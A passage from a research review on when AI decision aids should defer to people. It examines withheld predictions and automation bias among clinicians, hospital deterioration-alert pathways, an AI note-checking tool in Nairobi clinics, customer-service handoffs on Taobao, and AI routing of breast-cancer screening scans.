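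The AI deferred when it estimated that a person was more likely than the model to be right. People who knew about the deferral labelled 84.5% of photographs correctly, compared with 83.7% for people who did not know, and the difference was not significant. The group with random photographs labelled 67.1% correctly. The AI alone would have been right on 60% of the deferred photographs, so people did better than the AI on these cases.

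Almost all the benefit therefore came from which photographs people received. This result does not contradict the small gain from the notice in the camera-trap experiment, because with about 65 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 4 percentage points.

Hemmer and colleagues suggest that deferral improved performance partly by making people more confident in their abilities. But they measured confidence after the task, so people may have felt more capable because their photographs were easier.

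### Clinicians and withheld predictions

A decision aid for doctors often makes several predictions about one patient and may withhold only some of them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), any combination of these, or none. Each disease had its own treatment, so every patient required three decisions.

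Each clinician first treated three patients without the aid, then six with it. The aid scored each disease from 0 to 100. Three of the six aided cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had classed as harmful. One group of 125 clinicians saw every score. The other group, of 134, saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each harmful prediction, along with the patient's other scores. Before starting, they had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the disease.

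The table covers only decisions about diseases for which the aid's prediction was classed as harmful.

| | No aid | Harmful predictions shown | Harmful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Disease missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
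| Disease diagnosed wrongly | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to about its unaided level but did not reduce missed treatment. The rise in missed treatment from 31% to 42% was significant, but the difference in treatment accuracy between 62% and 55% was not. The main tests compared each aided group with unaided decisions, so they do not directly establish that withholding the harmful predictions was better than showing them.

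The evidence of harm is weaker for diagnoses. Jabbour and colleagues chose diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome before collecting data, and withholding the aid's answer restored it almost completely. Clinicians missed more disease than they did unaided, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The diagnostic results suggest that clinicians became more reluctant to diagnose a disease, rather than worse at recognising it. They missed more disease but also made fewer false diagnoses. Their sensitivity (d′), calculated from these rates, was about 0.86 without the aid and 0.91 with predictions withheld. But for treatment, d′ fell from about 0.75 to 0.43, so reluctance alone does not explain those results. All these estimates are uncertain. Clinicians also did the unaided cases first every time, so some of the change could reflect a general drift in their responses during the survey.

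### A rule that knew the answers

The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and only about one in ten of the withheld predictions was right. Using the diagnoses let them study how clinicians respond to deferral without the effects of a poor deferral rule, but no working aid could select predictions to withhold this accurately.

A realistic rule would withhold correct predictions more often, and clinicians would lose the benefit of seeing them. Seeing predictions that were mostly right raised treatment accuracy from 76% to 81%. As a rough guide, if withholding a wrong prediction raises accuracy by 5 percentage points, as it did here, and withholding a right one lowers it by 5, then withholding improves accuracy only when more than half of the withheld predictions are wrong. In the camera-trap system, about 42% of the deferred predictions were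 wrong.

### Earlier experience with decision aids

The rise in missed treatment came mostly from clinicians who had never used a decision aid at work. Among these 181 clinicians, missed treatment was 13 percentage points higher when the aid withheld its predictions than when they had no aid. Among the 78 who had used one at work, it was 2 points higher, and their treatment accuracy returned to its unaided level of 61%.

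Experience may have taught those clinicians that they can infer little about a patient from a missing prediction. But Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference for significance, and the group with withheld predictions included only 37 experienced clinicians, some of whom had rarely used such aids. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be men and to be physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants.

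The difference in professional role probably does not explain the result, since missed treatment rose by 11 points among physicians and 10 points among the other clinicians. Age, sex or chance could still explain it.

### Why the results differ

Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent. The fall in false diagnoses fits this explanation. Similar evidence comes from breast-cancer screening, where computer aids highlight suspicious areas on a mammogram. *The message matters* (2024) cites studies in which people missed more cancers when the aid failed to highlight them than when there was no aid. In an experiment reported in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), people also missed many cancers when the aid gave no cue.

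But those aids gave no deferral message. When an aid searches an image and highlights nothing, people can reasonably take that as some evidence that the image is clear. The clinicians had confirmed that a deferral was not evidence either way, so if they treated it as reassurance, a single explanation had not been enough.

The scores that remained visible may also have drawn attention away from the missing ones. If the aid gives heart failure a high score and withholds its score for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily and may seem to explain the patient's symptoms. This could not happen in the two image experiments, where each image needed only one answer. Researchers could test this explanation by withholding the same score each time and varying whether the other scores are visible.

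Bondi and colleagues suggest that the deferral notice helped because it made people realise the image was difficult and concentrate harder. This is a guess, since they did not record how long people took. In the clinical experiment, people rated cases as slightly harder when predictions were withheld (1.27 on a four-point scale, versus 1.17 unaided). The typical time for the whole survey was 20 minutes in that group and 19 in the other, so there is little sign of extra effort. Extra effort might also help less in a clinical case if the evidence is ambiguous.

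Expertise is a less convincing explanation. The image experiments used lay participants, but two wildlife experts who tried the camera-trap task also did better with the deferral notice. Clinicians with longer training showed about the same rise in missed treatment as the others. Bondi and colleagues doubted that their results would hold for other tasks and users.

### When deferred cases are unusual

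Reading a deferral as "no disease" can be especially dangerous because many rules defer when disease is unusually likely. Suppose a disease affects 5% of patients, and a well-calibrated aid defers whenever it puts the probability between 20% and 80%. At least 20% of the deferred patients will have the disease, which is at least four times the rate among all patients.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found a similar pattern with chest X-rays. They tested three deferral rules on a set of images, few of which showed a collapsed lung. When the rules deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those that showed a collapsed lung. A deferred image was therefore about four or five times as likely as the average image to show one.

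An unusual mix of cases can also change how accurately people judge them. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth, with no deferral message. People classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. They also did worse on non-smooth galaxies when those were the majority.

The researchers suggest that people expected a more even mix and changed some correct answers to match it. If so, people reviewing deferred cases in which disease is common might miss some of it because they doubt that so many patients are ill. Accuracy figures from an ordinary mix of cases would then overestimate how well people handle deferred cases, even if those people ignored the deferral message.

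### Withholding when advice would not help

A low score means that the model may be wrong, but it does not show whether a person would do better without the model's answer. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, propose a threshold on the expected benefit instead:

Benefit of showing = chance of a wrong decision without the output − chance of a wrong decision with it

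If people misjudge a kind of case 40% of the time alone and 25% of the time with the aid's output, showing the output prevents 15 errors per 100 cases. The aid should show its output only when doing so reduces errors. To estimate this reduction, a designer needs decisions on the same cases from people who saw the output and people who did not.

In a simulation based on recorded decisions about fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% with advice on every email. Showing advice only where the estimated benefit was greatest raised accuracy to about 81%. But this simulation also assumes that people respond to occasional advice as they did when they always or never received it.

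Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two experiments with 545 people in total, comparing this rule with letting people request advice themselves. On distorted photographs, people were right 80% of the time with the rule and 77% when they could request advice. On emails, accuracy did not differ significantly (82% and 83%). People followed 85% of the email advice the rule gave them, compared with 96% of the advice they had requested.

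An aid can also wait until the person has answered before showing or withholding its estimate. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, had 1,096 people predict whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. One group saw the aid's estimate only when a second model predicted that it was likely to be more accurate than their own. This group made better predictions than people who always saw the estimate after answering. Withholding estimates at random did not help.

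The selective advice also changed the kind of errors people made. Noti and Chen counted predictions above 30% as "high risk". By that measure, people given selective advice wrongly rated 22.9% of the defendants who kept to the terms as high risk, compared with 38.0% when they always saw the estimate. But they missed 51.4% of those who broke the terms, compared with 41.8%. About a third of the defendants broke the terms, so selective advice prevented roughly 102 false alarms per 1,000 defendants and added 31 misses. It would be the worse choice for anyone who considered a miss more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

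### What a deferral message should say

None of these experiments compared wordings of a deferral message, so advice on wording has to be inferred from the errors people made. The message should tell users which question the aid has left unanswered and that a missing answer does not mean a negative one. "The model defers to you" conveys neither point. The explanation should appear with each deferred case, because a compulsory explanation at the start did not prevent the clinicians' misses.

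If the designer has records of earlier deferrals, the message can also show how often the condition was present. It could read, "Pneumonia: no estimate. This does not mean pneumonia is unlikely. Of 100 earlier patients with no estimate, 40 had it." The number must come from deferred cases, because the rate among all patients could be much lower. Including it would also help people who expect the deferred cases to be a more ordinary mix.

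The message should usually leave out the uncertain prediction if the model is wrong about as often as it is right and people tend to make the same mistakes as the model. If the withheld predictions are mostly right, a designer should test whether people do better when they see the prediction with a warning.

Asking for a separate judgement on each deferred question is sensible but may not be enough. The clinicians already had to rate the likelihood of all three diseases for every patient, and they still missed needed treatments more often.

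Missed conditions are the main error to watch for, and designers should compare them with what people miss without the aid. Comparing only the two aided groups of clinicians would have hidden the problem.

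## Do flags work better when someone is assigned to respond?

They probably do, but it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the assignment itself. Some hospitals that assigned specific people to answer alerts saw fewer deaths, but they also had new prediction models, extra nurses or new monitors. A written rule about whom to call is not enough, because staff often do not make the call.

Hospitals offer the best evidence because they have paired similar alerts with many different responses. Most of these alerts warn that a patient is at risk, not that an aid's output is uncertain, but either kind can go unread or reach someone who lacks the time or authority to act on it.

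The size of the benefit may not carry over to uncertainty flags. A team that answers a deterioration alert brings treatments such as fluids and antibiotics, while someone who answers an uncertainty flag mainly brings another judgement. The benefit therefore depends more on how well that judgement complements the aid's.

### From alert to treatment

An alert helps a patient only if someone sees it, believes it and passes it to a person who can act. That person must then come in time with a treatment that works. The shares of patients who get past each stage multiply:

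Patients helped = patients who deteriorate × share flagged × share answered in time × share helped by the response

Suppose 100 patients deteriorate and an aid flags 50 of them. Staff answer a quarter of those alerts in time, and the response helps 40% of the patients who get it, so five patients benefit. A better aid that flagged 70 patients would raise that to seven, while answering three-quarters of the original alerts in time would raise it to 15. Neither change would help patients if the response itself were ineffective.

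*Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) reviewed 31 studies of the stages up to the call for help. Some failures happen before an alert appears. Many hospitals use an early warning score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. Kolic and colleagues found that staff had miscalculated it for 18.9% of patients.

Automatic monitoring can prevent some of these errors, but it does not ensure that anyone acts. Tirkkonen and colleagues found more complete records of vital signs on wards with automated monitors than on ordinary wards (96% compared with 74%). Yet failures to call the emergency team for patients who met the criteria were also more common on the monitored wards (81% compared with 53%). More complete records make missed calls easier to detect, so the higher rate does not prove that staff with monitors responded less.

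Staff who see a warning may not think they need to call a team. Shearer and colleagues found that bedside staff thought they had the situation under control in 51.8% of missed calls. Hierarchy can also delay a call. In a survey of Canadian nurses, 75.9% said they would alert the responsible doctor before calling the team, and 15.4% feared criticism.

In nine of the studies, calls were late or missing for 21.4% to 57% of patients who met the criteria. Patients with late calls were more likely to die. In an analysis of the MERIT trial, which compared hospitals with and without medical emergency teams, their odds of death were 1.79 times as high. The delay may not have caused all of these extra deaths, since patients whose decline is hard to recognise may also be hard to treat.

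### A clear rule and few calls

Considine, Hutchinson and colleagues (2023), in *Vital sign assessment and nursing interventions in medical and surgical patients*, audited records from 36 wards in four hospitals in Victoria, Australia, in 2016 and 2017. Each of the 10,383 audits covered one patient's records for a day.

These wards had a clear escalation pathway. Colour-coded paper charts showed nurses when a vital sign had crossed a limit and what response it required. Nurses had to call ward doctors and senior ward nurses for moderate abnormalities, and a team of intensive-care clinicians for more severe ones. A third team dealt with cardiac arrests.

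At least one trigger was present in 25.8% of audits, and staff had recorded the required call in only 26.8% of those. The rate was 26.3% for moderate abnormalities and 31.9% for severe ones. All four audits with a cardiac-arrest trigger had a call.

The next table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how often a call followed different moderate abnormalities. Some audits had more than one.

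| Trigger | Audits | Call recorded |
|---|---|---|
| High temperature | 172 | 68% |
| High blood pressure | 218 | 50% |
| Low blood pressure | 382 | 38% |
| Fast heart rate | 443 | 26% |
| Low blood oxygen | 335 | 13% |
| Reduced consciousness | 313 | 7% |
| Low temperature | 294 | 7% |

Staff called for help about ten times as often for a high temperature as for reduced consciousness, although the rule required a call for both. They seem to have judged for themselves which triggers mattered and which they could manage without help.

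Patients sometimes received care without a call. Nurses recorded at least one action, such as giving medicine or adjusting oxygen, in 29.5% of audits with moderate triggers and 63.7% of those with severe ones. But in at least 44% of the audits with moderate triggers, staff recorded neither a call nor a nursing action, though they may have acted without recording it.

The records came from PRONTO, a randomised trial of whether facilitators could get nurses to follow the pathway more often. For six months, facilitators, including two on each ward, helped staff on 18 wards overcome obstacles to monitoring patients and calling for help. Staff on the other 18 wards received the policy at meetings and by email, along with details of free online courses. Considine and colleagues report no significant difference between the groups in monitoring, calls or nursing actions, either 6 or 12 months later.

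This is a fairly direct test of encouragement, because both groups already had the same kind of triggers and teams. It did not test a change in who was responsible, since nurses still had to decide whether to call. Change may also take longer than a year. Difonzo describes a hospital study in which late calls had fallen from 40.3% to 22% five years after a rapid response system began.

### Taking the call out of the ward nurse's hands

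Kaiser Permanente, a US healthcare provider, built a programme in which a model estimates every hour each patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. An alert goes off when the risk reaches 8%, which happens about once a day for every 35 patients. Ward nurses do not have to notice the alert or decide whether to pass it on.

The alert goes to a specially trained remote nurse, who reviews the patient's chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. The rapid-response nurse follows a set procedure to assess the patient, then calls the patient's doctor. The doctor can start a rescue protocol, request an urgent palliative-care consultation, or both. The remote nurse then follows the case to make sure staff keep to the programme's standards. Rapid-response nurses are on duty around the clock and have no regular patients, so they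 do not have to fit alerts around a full workload.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studied the programme as Kaiser introduced it at different times in different hospitals. All 21 hospitals eventually adopted it, but the main analysis covers 19 because the two pilot hospitals had used a different protocol.

Among patients who reached the alert threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days when the programme was running, compared with 20.4% when it was not. After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals and for trends over time, the estimated risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Patients who never reached the threshold were no more likely to die while it was running, so there was little sign that the programme had drawn care away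 from them.

This result was achieved even though the model caught only 49% of deteriorations at the chosen threshold. Many alerts must also have been false, since a patient at exactly 8% risk has a 92% chance of not deteriorating in the next 12 hours. The remote nurses handled the alerts first, which spared ward staff many of the interruptions that can lead people to override alerts.

But the study was not randomised. Only the first three hospitals started in random order, and the other 16 started in an order chosen for practical and geographic reasons. The comparison group also included patients from the year before the programme began. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant changes in treatments, vital-sign measurements or care directives that could explain the lower mortality, and they could not rule out a broader change in hospital culture.

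### Other programmes and what followed their alerts

A system can also message responders automatically, so that staff don't have to decide whether to call. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) compared about a year before and a year after such a change on two wards of a UK hospital. Hospital policy already required staff to contact the nurse in charge at an early warning score of 3, a doctor and a member of the response team as well at 6, and a senior doctor at 9.

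The new system sent the patient's score, location and trend to pagers carried by ward nurses and the response team. Notifications to the team rose from 405 to 524, although the share of patients who reached a score of 6 hardly changed. The team gave antibiotics after 60% of notifications, up from 47%. Hospital deaths fell from 8.1% to 6.5% of patients, and cardiac arrests fell from 14 to 2.

Since the written policy stayed the same, automatic routing may have made the difference. But the wards also gained monitors that calculated the scores, and 278 patients wore wireless sensors, so staff may have known about problems sooner. More patients who triggered a notification had orders not to attempt resuscitation (135 compared with 99), which could explain part of the fall in recorded cardiac arrests. The fall in deaths was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), and other changes over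 time could also have contributed.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) uses a stronger comparison. At one academic hospital, when a patient's risk score reached a set threshold, an alert started a joint workflow for nurses and doctors. The researchers compared patients just above the threshold with those just below it. These patients should be almost equally ill, and they share the same wards and staff, so a general improvement in care cannot easily explain a sudden difference in their outcomes.

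At the threshold, the programme lowered the risk of an emergency-team call, a move to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points, with a wide confidence interval of 0.8 to 20.1 points. The outcome is also hard to interpret because a call to the emergency team counts as a bad result. If the workflow brought a ward doctor to the bedside sooner, it could have reduced these calls without making patients healthier.

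Sending alerts to a response team does not always reduce deaths. Escobar and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues (2014) in which automated alerts went to such a team. Patients whose alerts reached clinicians had shorter hospital stays, but they were no less likely to need intensive care or die. The trial was much smaller than the Kaiser study and could have been too small to detect a modest reduction in deaths. Bedoya and colleagues (2019) also found no change in deaths or intensive-care admissions with an automated early warning score. Excessive alerts frustrated clinicians, and ward nurses largely ignored the score.

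| Study | What followed the alert | Result | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedoya and colleagues | Ward nurses largely ignored it | No change in deaths | Too many alerts |
| Kollef and colleagues | Message to a response team | Shorter stays, no change in deaths | Trial too small to detect a modest change in deaths |
| Subbe and colleagues | Automatic page to ward nurses and response team | Deaths fell from 8.1% to 6.5% | New monitors, changes over time |
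| *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* | Joint workflow for nurses and doctors | Emergencies fell by 10.4 points | Workflow may have replaced some team calls |
| Escobar and colleagues | Remote nurse, then response nurse, then doctor | Deaths of 15.8%, compared with 20.4% | New model, dedicated nurses, change in culture |

A better source of information may matter as much as the response. A trial summarised in NEJM Clinician randomised 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to test an early warning system that applied machine learning to nurses' records as they wrote them. Earlier systems that used vital signs and laboratory tests had mixed results. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the new system and 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death per 250 patients.

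Nurses' records may reveal concerns that vital signs do not yet show. This trial is stronger evidence than the Kaiser rollout that an alert programme can save lives, because units were assigned to it at random. But it compared units that had the system with units that did not, so it tested the prediction and the response together and cannot show how much a particular response contributed.

### Coloured alerts in Nairobi clinics

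A tool called AI Consult checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, provide most of the care. When an officer finishes a section of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, a language model reviews it and returns a colour. Both studies below used GPT-4o. The colour flags a possible mistake by the clinician, not the model's uncertainty about its own advice.

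| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | Choose whether to open the advice |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | Read and acknowledge the advice before continuing |

Clinicians could leave their decision unchanged even after a red alert. The pathway required them to look at the warning but did not send the case to anyone else.

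WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case where every stage worked. A clinical officer heard a possible sign of a heart defect in an infant and credited the tool with helping her catch it. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the rollout of an AI decision-support tool to about half of Penda's clinicians. They tracked the share of visits in which the last alert in any category was still red. For clinicians without the tool, they ran the model but hid its output.

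At first, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so requiring clinicians to acknowledge red alerts had made little difference. Penda then started coaching clinicians, discussing successful cases and showing each clinician how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

Independent physicians also reviewed a sample of the notes. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors and 6% fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues without it, but neither difference was statistically significant. Over the next seven weeks, they made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors, and both differences were significant.

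The coaching may have helped, but Penda improved the tool during the same period. Many clinicians had been getting feedback too late to use, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also adjusted the alert thresholds and asked clinicians to write their notes before the patient moved on to the pharmacy or laboratory. The study cannot separate the effect of coaching from the effects of these changes. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

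Tracking unresolved red alerts was useful because the colours reflected how often physicians found treatment errors: in 68% of visits that ended red, 54% of those that ended yellow and 34% of those that ended green. But the measure rewards clinicians for resolving alerts even when the model's advice is wrong. This problem would be worse with uncertainty flags. If managers ranked staff by how many flags they cleared, staff might learn to clear them quickly instead of checking the flagged cases.

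### The 2026 trial's effect on patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of the tool with 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included patients returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

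Treatment failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of 4,654 patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjusted result is in the opposite direction from the raw percentages, probably because some clinics had very different numbers of patients in the two groups. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other.

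The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer and 1 more failure per 1,000 patients.

The tool did improve the notes. Experts were more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement to make clinicians use the tool.

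There are two reasons to doubt that this weak response explains the lack of a clear benefit. The earlier rollout, which included coaching, did not clearly help patients either. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not significant.

Better decisions may also have little effect on illnesses that pass without treatment, as Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In the formula above, the share of patients helped by the response would then be small even if clinicians always followed the advice.

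### Is the pathway what makes the difference?

None of these studies changed who had to respond while keeping the alert, staff and equipment the same. PRONTO came closest, because it kept the same triggers and teams and changed only the support that nurses received, but it found no improvement. Subbe and colleagues found an improvement when they changed how alerts were routed, but they also changed the monitors.

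These results fit the idea that sending an alert straight to someone whose job is to answer it works better than urging busy nurses to call. But the studies that support it have weaker designs. The Kaiser and UK programmes reported fewer deaths, but neither was randomised. Kollef and colleagues randomised patients and found no change in deaths, even though their alerts also went to a response team.

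Better prediction could explain part of Kaiser's result, since its model used far more information than an early warning score calculated by hand. But better prediction is unlikely to be enough without a response. Escobar and colleagues doubt that more accurate models will necessarily improve outcomes, because clinicians may not use the predictions. Difonzo also cites meta-analyses in which rapid response systems reduced cardiac arrests and hospital deaths. Those systems generally rely on simple calling criteria, which suggests that a good response can help without an advanced model, but whether the systems work is still disputed.

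The effect of extra staff is harder to separate from the effect of the pathway. A rule that someone must assess the patient does little if that person has a full ward to look after. Kaiser Permanente (2020) credits workflow and close collaboration as well as its software, but its programme also relied on nurses with no regular patients. A hospital that copied the rule without these nurses would be testing a different programme, and many hospitals could not share remote nurses among 21 sites as Kaiser did.

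Incomplete reporting makes programmes even harder to compare. *From perception to response* (Dong and Yang, 2026), a review of 32 studies of wearable monitors for hospital patients, found that researchers often did not fully report the alarm settings, the required response or how well staff followed it. The evidence was stronger for detecting problems than for treating them.

A trial could separate the explanations by giving every ward the same number of extra nurses, then having half the wards use a simple score and half a better model. Within each half, some wards would leave the decision to the bedside nurse, and others would send the alert directly to a nurse who had to assess the patient within a set time. If the assigned nurse made the difference, those wards would have fewer deaths whether they used the score or the model. The trial would need to be large, because two active programmes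 are likely to differ less from each other than from no programme.

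## What happens when uncertain cases are passed to another person?

Passing a doubtful case to another person can protect the quality of decisions, but only if the case arrives early enough and the person has time to examine it. Most field evidence comes from systems that pass on cases for reasons related to doubt, such as a high risk of disease or a request the AI cannot handle, rather than for a low confidence score.

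### Design choices

Designers have to decide what triggers a transfer, who receives the case, what that person sees, how long they have and whether they can overrule the system. Suppose an AI that writes prescriptions stops whenever its confidence is below 80%. It could send the case to the patient's doctor, who knows them, or to an on-call pharmacist, who is easier to reach. The reviewer could see the AI's preferred drug, a list of candidate drugs or only the patient's records.

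These choices affect whether the reviewer can do better than the AI. A reviewer who sees the AI's preferred drug first may repeat the AI's mistake, and one with only a minute per case may approve the prescription without reading it. If the reviewer cannot change the prescription, the transfer only adds delay.

### Taking over from an AI in customer service

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 17-day experiment from August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer-service workers to supervise an AI that handled standard requests, while 345 others worked without it. These requests made up about 6% of chats, and workers in both groups handled the rest themselves.

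One algorithm checked the AI's chats for signs of customer frustration, and another for requests beyond the AI's abilities. When either found a problem, the worker took over and finished the chat. Workers could also step in on their own initiative.

The AI shortened the chats it was eligible to handle by about 15%, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within a week did not change significantly. Workers with the AI got ratings 0.09 points higher on the chats they handled themselves, perhaps because they switched away from those chats less often.

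Wang and colleagues compared the kinds of transfer by matching 11,069 of the AI's chats with similar chats that workers handled without the AI. The changes in chat length below are calculated from the study's logarithmic estimates.

| What happened | Chats | Chat length | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm found a request beyond the AI | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
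| Algorithm found frustration | 954 | 50% longer | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 1,362 | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (not significant) | Down 0.52 |
| AI finished alone | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

When a request was beyond the AI, workers kept quality at its usual level but took longer. They did much worse with frustrated customers. Wang and colleagues think these transfers came too late and that workers saw little point in trying. After taking over these chats, workers sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 in the other transfers, and took the initiative in 44% of them, compared with about 57%. Pay may also have contributed, because it depended on quality for the workers' own chats but only on volume for the kind the AI could handle.

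The comparison probably exaggerates how badly workers handled frustrated customers. The researchers matched chats on features such as the mood of the customer's first message, but not on whether the customer later became frustrated. Some customers lose patience with human workers too, so chats selected for frustration would look worse than their matches whatever the worker did. Workers may also have stepped in on chats they thought they could save. A fairer test of timing would randomly vary the level of frustration that triggers a transfer.

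Ratings also fell by 0.86 points when the AI finished alone, so the transfer cannot explain all the dissatisfaction. Wang and colleagues suggest customers disliked the AI's style. The algorithm may also have missed customers who were unhappy but did not show it in their messages.

### What clinicians want to see

A reviewer may need different information depending on why the AI is unsure. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 US clinicians to imagine that an AI prescribing new drugs had sent them a case because its confidence was low. In one scenario, the evidence did not clearly favour any of several defensible drugs. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data would not remove. In the other, the AI's training data included few similar patients, which is an example of epistemic uncertainty.

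| What the screen should show | Several drugs defensible | Patient unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing drugs with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

The preferences make sense because a list of drugs summarises real evidence when several are defensible, but the AI's ranking may be little better than a guess when the patient is unusual, and seeing it could still sway the reviewer. However, clinicians were divided about the unusual patient, and 22.7% said they would review both cases in the same way.

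These are stated preferences, since nobody reviewed an actual case. A screen that shows only the patient's data withholds the AI's answer, and in the experiment described earlier, clinicians missed more of the needed treatments when the AI's prediction was withheld than when they had no aid. The screen that many clinicians prefer could have the same effect. It would also require an AI that can distinguish the two kinds of doubt, and LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that real cases often involve both.

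About two-thirds of the clinicians surveyed (67.4%) said they would not permit AI prescribing unless the AI sent low-confidence cases for review, but they might not permit it even then. No more than about 5% supported letting an AI write new prescriptions without a clinician's approval. Most respondents came from one university hospital system, so other clinicians may have different views.

The clinicians also disagreed about who should set the confidence threshold. Only 5.3% chose the AI company, while 59.5% chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body representing several groups. A regulator that sets the threshold would also determine how many cases hospital staff have to review.

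### Extra readers for breast scans

Some breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every scan. An AI can save time by choosing which scans need both. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how, in the Swedish MASAI trial, two radiologists read each scan with a high AI risk score and one read each of the others. The radiologists also had the AI's help in reading the scans.

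MASAI randomly assigned 80,033 women to this system or to ordinary double reading. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, the first results showed 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and the AI cut the reading workload by 44.3%. If every scan would otherwise have had two readings, this means about 11% of scans went to a second reader.

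The trial is good evidence that a programme can give only selected scans a second reader without finding fewer cancers. It is weaker evidence for uncertainty flags, because the AI selected scans by risk rather than uncertainty. A scan would get two readers if the AI rated it almost certain to show cancer, but only one if it was ambiguous and had a middling score. Radiologists also used the AI to help them read the scans, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the result came from the routing.

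In ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective study, the AI acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. If its risk score passed a set level, the scan went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it, and people made the final decision. In a separate comparison, one radiologist plus the AI met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists, finding 261 cancers to their 250.

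Simulations are less reliable because they depend on assumptions about how radiologists would respond to the AI. *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence* applied AI routing to the records of 14,772 women, but the radiologists had read the scans without AI. Knowing that an AI had rated a scan as low-risk might have made them less careful.

*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* shows how much such assumptions can matter. It simulated an AI that removed low-risk scans so that no radiologist would see them. In one calculation, the removed scans included 141 cancers that radiologists had originally caught, while the remaining scans included 66 that they had missed. The system would miss 134 more cancers than ordinary reading if radiologists then found 10% of those 66, and 95 more if they found 70%.

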